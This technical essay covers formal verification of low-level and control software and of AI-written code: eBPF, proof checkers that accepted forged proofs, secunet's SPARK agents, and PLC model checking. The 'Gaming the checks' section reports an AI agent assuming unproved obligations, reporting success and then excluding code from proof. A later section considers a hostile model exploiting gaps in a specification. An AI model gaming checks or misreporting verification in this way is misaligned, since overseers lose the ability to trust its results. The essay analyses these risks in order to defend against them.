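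To find a proof, the prover has to search, choosing among many rules at every step, and no automated prover can find a proof for every safe program. A finished proof lists the rule and earlier steps used to derive each new step, so the checker only has to confirm that the rule was applied correctly. Necula and Lee's prover needed 5 to 10 seconds for a typical program in their main experiment, while the checker needed at most 2.4 milliseconds.

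### Four packet filters

That experiment used packet filters, small programs that examine each packet of data arriving from a network and decide whether to pass it to an application. The policy had four rules. A filter could read only the packet and a small scratch memory, write only to the scratch memory, and jump only forward, so that it always finished. It also had to leave certain processor registers unchanged. Necula and Lee wrote four filters in assembly language and optimised them by hand.

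| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that use the internet protocol (IP) | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP and address-lookup packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| Packets for one TCP port, which identifies an application | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

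They ran the filters on 200,000 packets recorded at their university. The usual method at the time, the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), interpreted each filter and checked its memory accesses as it ran. The filters with proofs were about ten times faster than BPF and about 25% faster than machine code with added run-time checks. Compared with BPF, the port filter made up for the time spent checking its proof after 1,200 packets, which took little more than a second to arrive on that network. Compared with the machine code with added checks, it took 28,000 packets.

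At the slowest measured rate, about 0.1 milliseconds per instruction, checking 100,000 instructions would take ten seconds even on that 1996 computer. But this estimate assumes that proofs grow in proportion to the code. Necula and Lee warned that proofs can grow exponentially when a program contains a long series of conditions. They suspected they had not run into this problem because people find such programs hard to understand and avoid writing them, but an AI agent may not avoid them.

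Loops were harder still, because each one needs an invariant. Necula and Lee had to write the invariant by hand for a checksum routine of only 39 instructions.

The policy does not mention which packets a filter should accept. A filter that rejects every packet satisfies all four rules.

### Linux checks programs without a proof

Linux now lets users load small programs into its kernel for networking, monitoring and security, through a system called eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter). The programs arrive without proofs, and a part of the kernel called the verifier analyses each one before it runs. This saves the producer the work of supplying a proof, but the verifier has to determine without one, in limited time, whether the program is safe.

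The verifier therefore records only a range of possible values and any known bits for each register, not how registers relate to one another. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program writes two records into an 800-byte buffer, one after the other. If the first takes up n bytes, the second starts at byte n and has at most 800 − n bytes, so it cannot go past byte 800. But the verifier treats the start and the length as unrelated numbers between 0 and 800, so it calculates that the second record could reach byte 1,600.

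Developers then have to rewrite safe code until the verifier accepts it. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) describes one team that split a program into seven parts and another that resorted to assembly language. Such changes get the code accepted but make it harder for people to read later.

The verifier has also accepted unsafe programs. *Unleashing Unprivileged eBPF Potential with Dynamic Sandboxing* (2023) counts 56 publicly listed eBPF vulnerabilities from 2010 to 2023, most of them in the verifier. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) explains that the verifier is large and changes with every kernel release, which makes it hard to keep correct.

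*eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger set of 2,766 eBPF vulnerabilities, 88% of them from the kernel's record of fixes rather than from public lists or automated reports. It attributes most of them, 1,851, to the runtime, which includes the kernel functions that eBPF programs call. It attributes 520 to the verifier and 222 to the compiler that turns eBPF programs into machine code. A proof about an eBPF program would not reveal a fault in a kernel function that the program calls.

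According to *SafeBPF* (2024), most Linux distributions now switch off eBPF for ordinary users by default. So in practice Linux relies partly on trusting whoever loads the program, which proof-carrying code was meant to make unnecessary.

### A proof checker that accepted forged proofs

In *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, Sun (2025) proposed adding proofs to the Linux verifier. When the verifier is about to reject a program, it sends the unresolved question to a solver outside the kernel. The solver returns a proof, which the kernel checks. The kernel's safety therefore depends on the checker, which has only about 5,000 lines of code, rather than on the solver, which has more than 500,000. With this system, called BCF, Linux could accept 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took up to about three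 seconds to check. The proof for the 800-byte buffer has 33 steps and relies mainly on the fact that n + (800 − n) = 800.

When Cai and colleagues tried to prove that BCF's checker was correct, they found 13 bugs. For some kinds of step, the checker accepted whatever equation the proof stated. Other bugs involved false rules, including one for comparing products. It implied that 64 × 2 is less than 0 × 2 exactly when 64 is less than 0. An 8-bit signed number cannot exceed 127, so 64 × 2 wraps around to −128, which makes the first comparison true while the second is still false. The rule looks right because both comparisons are false in ordinary arithmetic.

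Because anything follows from a contradiction, Cai and colleagues could use the rule to build a 13-step proof that the checker accepted as a response to any query from the verifier. They also showed that a kernel with this checker accepts forged proofs. Three decades earlier, Necula and Lee's rule for entry + 8 − 8 had guarded against the same kind of wrap-around.

At 200 lines an hour, a person could read the 5,000-line checker in 25 hours. But a reader who thinks in ordinary arithmetic could easily approve the false rule, and Cai and colleagues discovered that it was false only when their proof of it failed. The problem extends beyond BCF. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports soundness defects in three proof checkers.

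Cai and colleagues wrote a replacement, Keel, which comes with a proof of its correctness. They directed Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon, which helped write the code and the proofs, and the proof assistant Lean checked every proof. Keel rejects the forged proofs and is 1.3 times faster overall. The proof that its C code matches its specification is 52,398 lines long, ten times the length of the BCF checker, but nobody has to read it to rely on the result. Keel's users still have to trust Lean, the C compiler, the definition of machine arithmetic and the Linux verifier, which determines what must be proved.

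### From memory safety to stability

A controller that never touches the wrong memory can still make an engine's speed swing out of control. Control engineers prove that their designs are stable, which roughly means that disturbances do not grow. But Feron, in *Certifying controls and systems software*, observes that these proofs usually cover the design's equations and not the code. He and his colleagues set out to extend the proofs to the code.

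The simplest case is a controller that stores one number, x, and updates it in every cycle from an input u that lies between −1 and 1:

```
next x = 0.5 * x + u
```

If x is between −2 and 2, half of it is between −1 and 1, and adding u gives a number between −2 and 2. So once x is in this range, it stays there, which makes the range an invariant. The range from −1 to 1 is not an invariant, because x = 1 and u = 1 lead to 1.5. Once someone has found the right range, anyone can check it with a line of arithmetic.

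With several variables, separate ranges often fail. Take these two, without an input:

```
next x = 0.6 * x - 0.6 * y
next y = 0.6 * x + 0.6 * y
```

If x = 1 and y = −1, the next x is 1.2, which is outside the range from −1 to 1. No other pair of separate ranges is an invariant here either, unless both contain only 0. But x² + y² shrinks by 28% in every cycle, in this example from 2 to 1.44, so a point inside a circle centered at the origin stays inside it. As with the 800-byte buffer, the proof depends on a relationship between two numbers, which separate ranges cannot express.

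A quantity like x² + y², which shrinks in every cycle, is a Lyapunov function. The general form for linear controllers is xᵀPx, where x is now the list of all stored variables and P is a square table of numbers, or matrix. The points where xᵀPx is at most 1 form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. In the one-variable example, P is ¼, since x²/4 ≤ 1 means x lies between −2 and 2.

If one cycle without inputs changes x to Ax, where A is a matrix, the stability condition is that AᵀPA − P is negative definite, so xᵀPx falls in every cycle unless x is already 0. Optimisation software searches for a suitable P, and checking a given P takes only matrix arithmetic. *Credible Autocoding of Fault Detection Observers* (2013) notes that without this knowledge from control theory, general-purpose tools may be unable to find invariants for even simple controllers.

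The alternative is to prove that the generated code matches the engineers' diagram, as CopilotVerifier does for NASA's monitors. *Using Ellipsoidal Domains to Analyze Control Systems Software* (2009) gives a reason to prove stability on the code itself: Matlab, which many control engineers use, has no clear specification beyond the behavior of its one commercial implementation. A simple model can also turn into thousands of lines of cryptic C.

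### A turbofan controller

In *Verifiable Control System Development for Gas Turbine Engines* (2013), Pakmehr, Wang and colleagues tried this on the controller of the DGEN 380, a small turbofan for four- or five-seat light jets. The controller stores 11 variables, and its settings change with the speed of one of the engine's shafts. Optimisation software found an 11-by-11 matrix P, and the engineers added the ellipsoid it defines to the controller's diagram.

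An extended version of the code generator Gene-Auto writes the ellipsoid into the C code as a comment before and after the function that runs in every cycle. Between these comments, it adds ellipsoids for each line of code and names the method for proving each step. *From Design to Implementation* (Wang, Jobredeaux and colleagues, 2013) describes the comment language and an extension to Frama-C, a tool that checks such comments against the code. Frama-C has to prove that each line leads from one ellipsoid to the next and that the last one lies within the ellipsoid required at the end. If it succeeds, the guarantee holds for any number of cycles.

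The annotated code controlled a simulated engine well on a test bench with the real control unit. But the engineers had to change the controller to make the proof possible. They rewrote the parts in Matlab and removed a one-cycle delay because their optimisation software could not solve the problem with the delay included. In simulations, removing the delay made no noticeable difference. They also replaced the safety limiter, which keeps the engine within its operating limits, with the assumption that the limiter's output stays within a fixed bound, so the proof does not show that the limiter keeps the engine within those limits.

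The proof in the C code shows that the controller's own variables stay bounded as long as its inputs do. In the one-variable example, a broken sensor that delivers u = 10 could push x from 2 to 11 in one cycle, and the proof would not cover that case.

Showing that the engine also settles down requires a model of it. In a separate proof, Pakmehr and colleagues showed this for the engine, fuel pump and controller together, using a 16-by-16 matrix. Real engines are nonlinear, so they used linear approximations at four operating points. Their theorem requires the stability condition to hold throughout the engine's operating range, but they acknowledge that in practice engineers can check only a sample of points. A person can't tell from the C code whether four points are enough.

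Rounding also matters, because processors don't calculate exactly. With x = 2 and u = 1, the next x in the one-variable example is exactly 2, so rounding up even slightly would break the invariant. A slightly wider range solves the problem. If x lies between −2.01 and 2.01, the next x is at most 2.005, which leaves a margin of 0.005. That is tens of thousands of times larger than a typical rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic for numbers of this size. A controller with 11 variables needs a similar margin, but the margin is harder to calculate.

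At NASA's Ames Research Center, Ewen Denney and Bernd Fischer worked on more general policies for generated code, such as requiring that a program set every variable before using it and never read outside an array. At first they had the code generator write the comments needed for the proof. Later they built a tool that recognises the generator's typical patterns and adds the comments itself, so it also works with generators that engineers cannot modify. These policies apply to almost any program, but proving that code meets them does not show that a controller is stable.

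### Proofs for code that AI writes

Necula and Lee thought that one of the most serious obstacles to their method was the difficulty of producing proofs automatically. AI is now removing much of that difficulty. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code wrote a correctness proof for part of a compiler. The researchers gave high-level guidance, rarely had to help with the reasoning, and reviewed the result.

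*Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, a post by a former doctoral student of Necula's, suggests that AI agents that distrust each other could attach proofs to the code they exchange. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from code to an AI system's answers in general.

Proof size remains a practical concern. Cai and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to bring proof-carrying code to eBPF that ended after the proofs turned out very large. A talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2026) proposed a restricted language for eBPF proofs, designed around the facts such programs typically need.

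Better provers do not help when the policy leaves out something people care about. Dasu and colleagues found an eBPF program that the Linux verifier accepted even though it copied about 4 kilobytes of neighbouring kernel memory to user programs with every filename it reported. The leaked data included addresses that help an attacker locate parts of the kernel in memory.

A stability policy has similar gaps. Like the throttle function that always returns 0, a program that always keeps an engine's fuel valve shut could satisfy it. An AI agent rewarded for getting proofs accepted might deliver such a program, and the proof checker would correctly accept its proof.

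People therefore still have to read the policy. The four rules for packet filters take a minute to read and apply to any number of filters, so the work does not increase with the amount of code. Control software takes more work, because each new design needs its own ellipsoid and its own assumptions. A proof checker can check the ellipsoid, but an engineer has to judge whether the inputs stay within their bounds and whether the simplified model still resembles the engine, and must do so again whenever an agent changes the design.

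## AI agents that write code and its proof: the secunet experiment

Checking a proof is quick, but someone must first write the code and find the proof. At secunet, a German IT security company, AI agents did both. Philipp (2026) reports in *The Prover Is the Judge* that the agents wrote almost all of about 78,000 lines of security software, including encryption routines, secure network connections and a messaging client. Proof tools discharged all 49,280 of the software's proof obligations. The agents' human supervisor wrote no code or proofs.

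The software is written in SPARK, a subset of Ada designed for proof. Developers of safety-critical systems also use SPARK, so the same tools could check control software.

### How the agents worked

An agent starts from a published standard or a description in English. It writes tests and then contracts, which state what each function requires of its inputs and guarantees about its results. A contract for the throttle function might guarantee a result between 0 and 100. The agent then writes the code, adds loop invariants and runs the tests. It also runs GNATprove, a tool that derives proof obligations from the code and contracts and passes them to several solvers.

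When the solvers fail to prove an obligation, GNATprove reports where the problem is, often with values that break the contract. The agent has to work out whether the code is wrong, a contract or invariant is too weak, or the proof is too hard for the solvers. It tries simple remedies first, such as narrowing a variable's range. The solvers could not prove a few obligations, so the agent wrote proofs for them in the proof assistant Isabelle.

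The agent worked from a file of instructions and examples for SPARK. An AI research tool supplied the material for the first version, and after each project the agent added what it had learned. secunet began with GPT-5.5 and switched to Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money. It noticed no change in quality. The supervisor set the general direction, chose among options the agent proposed, and watched for cheating.

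The agents' work had to pass four kinds of automatic check.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof with GNATprove | The code meets its contracts for all inputs | Anything the contracts leave out |
| Known-answer tests, mostly from published standards | The code gives exactly the right output for the published inputs | Faults that affect only other inputs |
| Trials with independent programs such as OpenSSH | The two programs can communicate | Faults in functions that the trial does not use |
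| Timing tools | Running time did not reveal secret data in the trials | Leaks that the trials did not provoke |

The timing tools matter because an attacker can sometimes work out a secret key by measuring how long a program takes to run. A program can have this weakness even if it computes every result correctly.

### What the proofs cover

For most of the collection, the proofs show only the absence of run-time errors, meaning the program cannot overflow, read outside an array or use unset data. A throttle function that always returns 100 would meet this standard. Some modules are also proved functionally correct, meaning they compute the specified result for all inputs. This usually requires a ghost model, a simpler description of the right result that exists only for the proof and never runs.

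| Part | Lines | Proof obligations | Functional correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography library | 33,100 | 34,820 | SHA-2 and SHA-3, AES, X25519 |
| TLS connections and messaging client | 15,000 | 3,496 | None |
| Certificate authority | 17,300 | 2,696 | Only the code that reads incoming data |
| IKEv2, for private networks | 6,700 | 2,039 | None |
| SSH, for remote access | 3,800 | 1,190 | None |
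| Hash map, a lookup table | 1,800 | 5,039 | All of it |

The number of obligations is a poor measure of how much the proofs establish. The hash map has about 2,800 obligations per thousand lines, while the messaging client and its connections have about 230. A person wrote the hash map and its specification, so the agents' share was about 76,000 lines and 44,000 obligations. None of the connection software has been proved secure, and Philipp describes the SSH, IKEv2 and messaging programs as prototypes.

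He estimates that comparable verification by hand takes 20 to 40 times as long as supervising the agents, but he bases this on a single comparison. It involved FrodoKEM, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, designed to resist quantum computers. A junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write a comparable version and prove it free of run-time errors. Supervising the agent took about six hours, which gives a ratio of 40. Including review and building the instruction file lowers the ratio to about 20.

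Philipp calls the comparison illustrative only. An experienced developer would probably have needed less than six weeks, which would lower the ratio further. But even at a ratio of five, companies could verify software that they now only test. FrodoKEM, the SSH prototype and one other module together cost about €150 in AI fees and took 16 hours of supervision.

### Two faults that passed every proof

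FrodoKEM comes in several sizes. One step packs a secret message into a list of 64 numbers, and the agent's code put two bits into each. That is right for the smallest size, which has a 128-bit message, but the largest has a 256-bit message and needs four bits per number. Packing too few bits does not cause an overflow or a bad memory access, so GNATprove proved every obligation. The code also passed the published tests for the smallest size, and only the tests for the larger sizes exposed the fault.

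The SSH program had a subtler mistake. The program computes each encryption key by joining four items and hashing them, which scrambles them into a number that changes completely if the input changes at all. The standard puts a summary of the opening exchange second and a letter for the key's purpose third, but the agent swapped them. The opening exchange still worked because it does not use these keys, but the first encrypted message failed when the program connected to OpenSSH.

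Two copies of the agent's program would have communicated correctly with each other, because both would have made the same swap. The agent also wrote many of the tests, and Philipp warns that an agent can build the same wrong assumption into the code and its tests. Nobody at secunet audited those tests separately.

In both cases the proofs were correct, but no contract specified the number of bits or the order of the items. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications alongside the English text, so that a swapped item would cause a proof obligation to fail. Until then, a person has to compare the contracts with the standard.

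### Gaming the checks

Early in the project, when the agent could not prove some obligations, it set GNATprove to assume they were true and reported success. This is specification gaming, passing a check without doing what it was meant to ensure. A human reviewer noticed, and secunet added a rule against it to the instruction file. The agent stopped using that shortcut but later excluded code from the proof in many places.

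secunet can't simply ban such exclusions, because code that handles network connections needs them. It relies on the instructions and on human review instead. A program could at least list every assumption and every excluded part, and a reviewer could read that list without reading 78,000 lines of code.

The cryptography company Succinct did not have this trouble when it used Claude Opus to verify the mathematics in one of its papers. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the team never caught the model taking shortcuts that would have undermined the result. When a mistake in the trusted base weakened a theorem, Claude proved the stronger version anyway. But the team found most of the project's mistakes only after building a tool to audit the work, so a team without one could easily believe its work was sound when it wasn't.

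### The case for proof instead of review

Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that people should stop reviewing AI-written code and have the AI prove it correct. He wrote that it does not matter if the AI invents nonsense while looking for a proof, because the proof checker rejects the attempt and the AI tries again. Developers would look at the code as rarely as they now look at the machine code a compiler produces.

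Cost had been the main obstacle to proving software correct. As of 2009, the seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and proving them correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Kleppmann calculated that this was half a person-day per line of code, and he expected AI to make such proofs vastly cheaper.

Ten months later, Anthropic, which partnered with a company called Theorem, presented proofs for 123 open-source libraries in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). All belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running small test programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. Claude proved that 239 of these test programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*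 (2026). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

The proofs are about machine code for RISC-V processors, so unlike secunet's, they do not depend on a compiler. They are about 180 million lines long, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). At 200 lines an hour, a person would need 900,000 hours to read them. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the OSS-Fuzz tests had missed, and prepared fixes.

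These results make Kleppmann's forecast about cost look right, but the comparison with seL4 makes the AI's work seem stronger than it is. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires. The library proofs show only that the test programs do not crash, so an image library that turned every photograph black would pass. They also do not cover functions that no test program calls. Claude's proof that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows its published standard, which OpenNET also reports, is closer to what the seL4 team did.

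### What weaker checks miss

Proof still takes more work than other automatic checks, so many developers will prefer the easier ones. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) tried three kinds of check on 7,223 C++ programs written by AI and 1,695 written by people, all for the same programming-contest tasks.

| Check | AI programs with a reported problem | Human programs with a reported problem |
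|---|---|---|
| Searching the text for suspicious patterns (cppcheck) | 33–46%, depending on the model | 45% |
| Running tests with instruments that detect memory errors and overflows | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| Model checking, up to ten passes through each loop | 56.9% | 60.1% |

When the programs ran, the AI's code broke the rules 3.6 times as often as the human code. Its odds of doing so were still about twice as high after the researchers allowed for the task and the share of tests passed. Judged only by pattern searches, the AI's code looked about as safe as the human code. The model checker's results slightly favored the AI's code, but it reached a verdict on only 40% of the programs and often reported faults for inputs that the task had ruled out.

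The checks mostly found different faults. Among the programs that had run at least one test, the instruments flagged 657 and the model checker flagged 1,280, but both flagged only 120 of the same programs. The model checker reported success for 99 programs in which the instruments had caught a fault. One of these programs counted passes through a loop in a variable that overflows after about 2.1 billion passes, and the model checker had checked only ten. GNATprove avoids this limit because the agent supplies an invariant that holds for any number of passes.

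Mahmud and colleagues used three fairly small open models and make no claim about leading ones. Newer models probably write safer C++, but an auditor who reads "model checked" will still need to know how far the model checker searched.

### Can people spot a wrong specification?

Kleppmann conceded that the challenge would move to writing the specification. He considered that progress, because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof. He thought AI could help by translating between formal language and English, and he called the chance of losing subtleties in translation "a manageable risk".

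Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree that AI-written proofs find real bugs, but they argue that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck. Their employer sells verification services, so they have an interest in this view. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, thinks AI has made formal verification mainstream, but he still has little confidence in a system just because it is called formally verified, since people use the term for very different things.

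*SpecGuard* (2026) offers some evidence about where the errors arise. It describes a system that uses Lean to detect tests that contradict their task, and reports an audit of 99 of the system's wrong verdicts. None came from the proof checker, 20% came from specifications that were wrong or too narrow, and 69% came from the step that matches the specification to the tests.

People may also have to read a lot. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes how AI agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including the kind of protocol security that secunet left unproved. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof relies on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, which somebody has to trust or read. Reading those 26,000 lines at 200 lines an hour would take 130 hours.

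Reading is only useful if people notice mistakes. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions with assertions written by AI. An assertion here is a small specification, a condition that the function's result must meet. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were equally confident about both. Experience made no measurable difference.

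One function returns the elements that two lists share, without duplicates. The faulty assertion kept duplicates from the first list, so for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it required [1, 1] instead of [1]. Only 10% of the participants who saw the assertion noticed the error.

Suppose ten of every 100 specifications are wrong. Reviewers with these success rates would accept about 67 of the 90 correct ones and five of the ten wrong ones. Their review would reduce the share of wrong specifications only from 10% to 7%, and would send back about 23 correct ones.

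English explanations did not help overall. Participants did worse with an explanation that left out part of the assertion than with an exact one, and they were more confident than participants without an explanation. This casts some doubt on Kleppmann's idea that AI could translate specifications for people.

The experiment may exaggerate the danger of assertions that reject correct results and understate the danger of assertions that are too weak. All its faulty assertions were of the first kind. A prover often exposes that mistake because correct code cannot meet the assertion, although an agent might change the code to fit. A specification that is too weak is worse because faulty code can meet it and the proof still succeeds. Participants' ratings of how complete the correct assertions were correlated only weakly (0.18) with the share of bugs those assertions could catch.

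Experts overlook weak specifications too. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes a weak specification for a function like the one with the two lists. The specification requires every element of the result to appear in both lists and forbids duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it strong, but a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

Slow and systematic review seems to work better. In *AuXSpec* (2026), one author, who knew Lean well, compared each part of 300 formal problems with its English description. The reviewer had to support every reported error with a test case and a corrected file. Of the 22 problems with confirmed errors, the reviewer found 21 and an attempted proof revealed the other. Nobody knows how many errors both missed, so the reviewer's true success rate may be lower than 21 in 22.

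People can also check a specification without reading formulas. *Intent Formalization* describes a method in which the user approves or rejects concrete tests, and the tool discards candidates that disagree with the user's answers. An engineer asked what the throttle should do at a command of 4,000 might well think of the broken sensor. *claimcheck* (Amster, 2026) uses one AI model to translate the specification back into English without access to the requirement, and another to compare the translation with the requirement. The comparison was less accurate when the second model was also given the formal version.

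It seems unwise to let an AI derive the specification from the code. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), three models received a requirement and code that violated it. A correct specification should have made verification fail because of the fault, but each model wrote one that did so for only about a quarter of the programs.

### From cryptography to control software

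A wrong specification is unusually easy to catch in cryptography. Standards come with correct outputs for sample inputs, anyone can test an implementation by connecting it to OpenSSH, and a single wrong bit usually makes decryption fail at once. These checks exposed the two faults at secunet.

A new engine controller can't be checked against published answers, because the right fuel command depends on the engine, its load and what happened in earlier cycles. Usually there is also no independent version to compare it with. A wrong controller may work for years before it fails. For example, the throttle function with the wrong limit of 149 would work until a command exceeded 100.

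Engineers have partial substitutes. If the new controller replaces an old one, they can compare its commands with recordings of the old one's commands, though these include the old controller's faults and do not cover new functions. They can also run the new controller against a simulated plant, which may differ from the real one. Philipp suggests having independent agents write several versions from the same standard, but these could share mistakes, as versions by separate human teams did.

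Functional correctness may also be harder to prove for control software. The agents proved it for modules that work on whole numbers and bits, whose mathematics was simple enough to model. Many controllers use floating-point arithmetic, which caused false alarms in NASA's CopilotVerifier, and their specifications have to refer to the plant, the physical system being controlled.

Proof of the absence of run-time errors carries over well to control software, because the property means the same thing for any program. GNATprove can rule out an overflow in a throttle calculation without any information about the car. secunet's approach to timing should carry over too. The developers checked timing, which no proof covered, with an automatic test that the agent had to pass, and engineers could do the same for the time limit on each control cycle.

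### If the author means to mislead

Kleppmann's argument is about a model that makes mistakes. A model might also write deliberately harmful code, because of its training or because somebody has tampered with it. As with proof-carrying code, a sound proof still guarantees the property it states. But the model must not be able to change the specification, add assumptions or exclude code from the proof. The proof checker must also be free of faults that the model could exploit, and researchers have forged proofs for the checker proposed for Linux.

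secunet's arrangement would not stop a hostile author. The agent wrote the contracts as well as the code, and the rules against shortcuts depended on instructions and human attention. Chaudhuri and colleagues separate the roles more strictly. A person guides the agent that writes the specifications, and Lean accepts the other agents' proofs only if they establish the approved version.

Even with that separation, a hostile author can still do anything the specification does not forbid. A throttle program proved only to be free of run-time errors can open the throttle fully at any time, and so can one proved to return a result between 0 and 100. A hostile author will look for such gaps, though an honest one might never write code that exploits them. Testing is a poor defence, because the author can write the program to misbehave only in circumstances that testers are unlikely to try.

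If the hostile model also writes the specification, people have to find the gap by reading. Kaufman and Murali's participants accepted half of the faulty assertions even when nobody was trying to fool them, and incomplete explanations made people more confident. It would be safer for people, or at least a different model, to write the specification and finalize it before the hostile model starts work. A brake that overrides the throttle would also help, provided the same model did not write the brake's software.

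## AI-written programs for factory and plant controllers

AI already writes control software for programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that operate conveyors, pumps, robots and other factory machines. PLCs also control oil pipelines, electricity grids and nuclear power plants (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, *LLM4PLC*, 2024). Unlike secunet's agents, which had to prove their code correct, AI systems for PLCs rely more on model checking and test runs.

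### The scan cycle and Structured Text

In each control cycle, called a scan, a PLC runs its whole program and only then sets its outputs, such as valves and motors. Each output keeps its value in the next scan unless the program changes it.

The international standard IEC 61131-3 defines five programming languages for PLCs. Engineers draw diagrams in some of them, but Structured Text looks like an ordinary programming language, so most AI systems write in it. Mező and Jacsó (2026) point out in *Recent Advances in PLC Programming Using Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* that companies rarely publish working PLC programs, so these systems have little to learn from. A program written for one supplier's PLC also may not run on another's.

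### Two valves that must never be open together

Suppose a tank has a fill valve and a drain valve, and an operator controls them with three buttons. A valve should stay open after the operator releases its button, until she presses stop. A first attempt in Structured Text might look like this:

```
IF fill_button  THEN fill_valve  := TRUE; END_IF;
IF drain_button THEN drain_valve := TRUE; END_IF;
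IF stop_button  THEN fill_valve  := FALSE;
                     drain_valve := FALSE; END_IF;
```

The property to check is that `fill_valve` and `drain_valve` are never both TRUE at the end of a scan. A model checker is a program that explores every state a system can reach. Here it starts with both valves closed and tries all eight combinations of the three buttons. If it reaches a state that breaks the property, it returns the steps that led there, called a counterexample. In this program, a single scan with both buttons pressed breaks the property.

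An obvious fix is to change the second line to `IF drain_button AND NOT fill_button`, so that the program ignores the drain button while someone is pressing the fill button. The model checker then finds a longer counterexample.

| Program | Scan | Buttons pressed | Fill valve afterwards | Drain valve afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | Fill and drain | Open | Open |
| After the first fix | 1 | Fill | Open | Closed |
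| After the first fix | 2 | Drain | Open | Open |

The fix looked at the buttons, but the fill valve stays open after the operator has released its button. Each line has to look at the other valve instead:

```
IF fill_button  AND NOT drain_valve THEN fill_valve  := TRUE; END_IF;
IF drain_button AND NOT fill_valve  THEN drain_valve := TRUE; END_IF;
```

If the operator now presses both buttons, the first line opens the fill valve and the second leaves the drain valve closed. The program can reach only three states: both valves closed, only the fill valve open, or only the drain valve open. The model checker tries eight button combinations from each, 24 steps in all, and never finds both valves open. The result holds for any number of scans, because no combination leads out of these three states.

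### Why model checking stops scaling

The tank program stores two yes-or-no values, which give four possible states. Each further yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states, so 30 variables give 2³⁰, or about a billion. This growth is called state explosion. A model checker that examined a million states a second would need 18 minutes for 30 variables and almost 36 years for 50. A single 32-bit number adds as many states as 32 yes-or-no variables, and every timer adds more because it stores the time that has passed.

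Model checkers can reduce the work by describing many states with one formula instead of visiting each state, exploring only a limited number of scans, or leaving out variables that cannot affect the property, such as a lamp on the tank's control panel. The particle physics laboratory CERN has used the tool PLCverif on its PLC programs since 2019, according to *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026). PLCverif translates a program for several model checkers, and engineers can state properties by filling in ready-made sentence patterns.

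Large industrial programs usually need some simplification as well, and a proof about a simplified program may not hold for the real one.

### Thirteen units from a train's brakes

A study at Mälardalen University in Sweden shows how much people may have to simplify. In *A Verification-Aware Pipeline for Programmable Logic Controllers*, Salari, Enoiu and colleagues verified 13 program units from a train's brake controls. A program unit is a self-contained part of a programmable logic controller (PLC) program, here drawn as a block diagram. One tool translated each diagram into Python. Another, Nagini, derived proof obligations from the Python and its contracts, which a solver then proved. Each unit took 22 to 32 seconds.

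Preparing the proofs took much more human work. The researchers had to specify the behaviour of suppliers' blocks that the translator did not recognise. A language model drafted the contracts, but many drafts failed, and the researchers corrected them by hand.

The researchers left out units that Nagini could not easily handle, such as those that used suppliers' blocks with hidden internal states or depended on exact floating-point results, so 13 out of 13 is not a success rate. Of the 13 units, they modelled six in full and simplified another six. For the largest, which has 58 blocks and controls the brake that holds a stationary train, they verified a summary of the requirements instead of the diagram.

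They also reduced each timer to a flag that records whether it has expired. In the printed version, the flag turns on as soon as the timer's input does, so a proof that uses it could not reveal a delay wrongly set to 30 seconds instead of three. One of the printed sample checks compares a specification with itself, so it would pass whatever the brake program did. The main worked example does compare the translated program with a separate specification.

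The study also exposed a bug in Nagini. The contract for the largest unit returned seven values together, but Nagini could handle only six and stopped with an internal error. Its developers fixed the bug, and the proof then succeeded. The bug delayed the work but was not dangerous, unlike the bugs that let the Linux proof checker accept forged proofs.

### LLM4PLC and Agents4PLC

In LLM4PLC (January 2024), a language model writes a design and then a program. A compiler and a model checker look for errors, which the language model then tries to correct. This raised the share of successful programs from 47% to 72%. But the model checker examines a model of the design that the language model wrote, so the final program can still contain faults that the design does not.

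In *Agents4PLC*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) had the model checker examine the program itself. With the language model GPT-4o, every program compiled, but the programs passed verification on only eight of 16 easy tasks and two of seven medium ones.

In one example, a lamp should be on only when someone presses the first of two buttons and not the second. The property, written with one of PLCverif's patterns, requires the lamp to be on at the end of any scan in which the first button is pressed and the second is not. Anyone can read that sentence, but a program that never turns the lamp off would also satisfy it.

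### SemaPLC: checking what the program does when it runs

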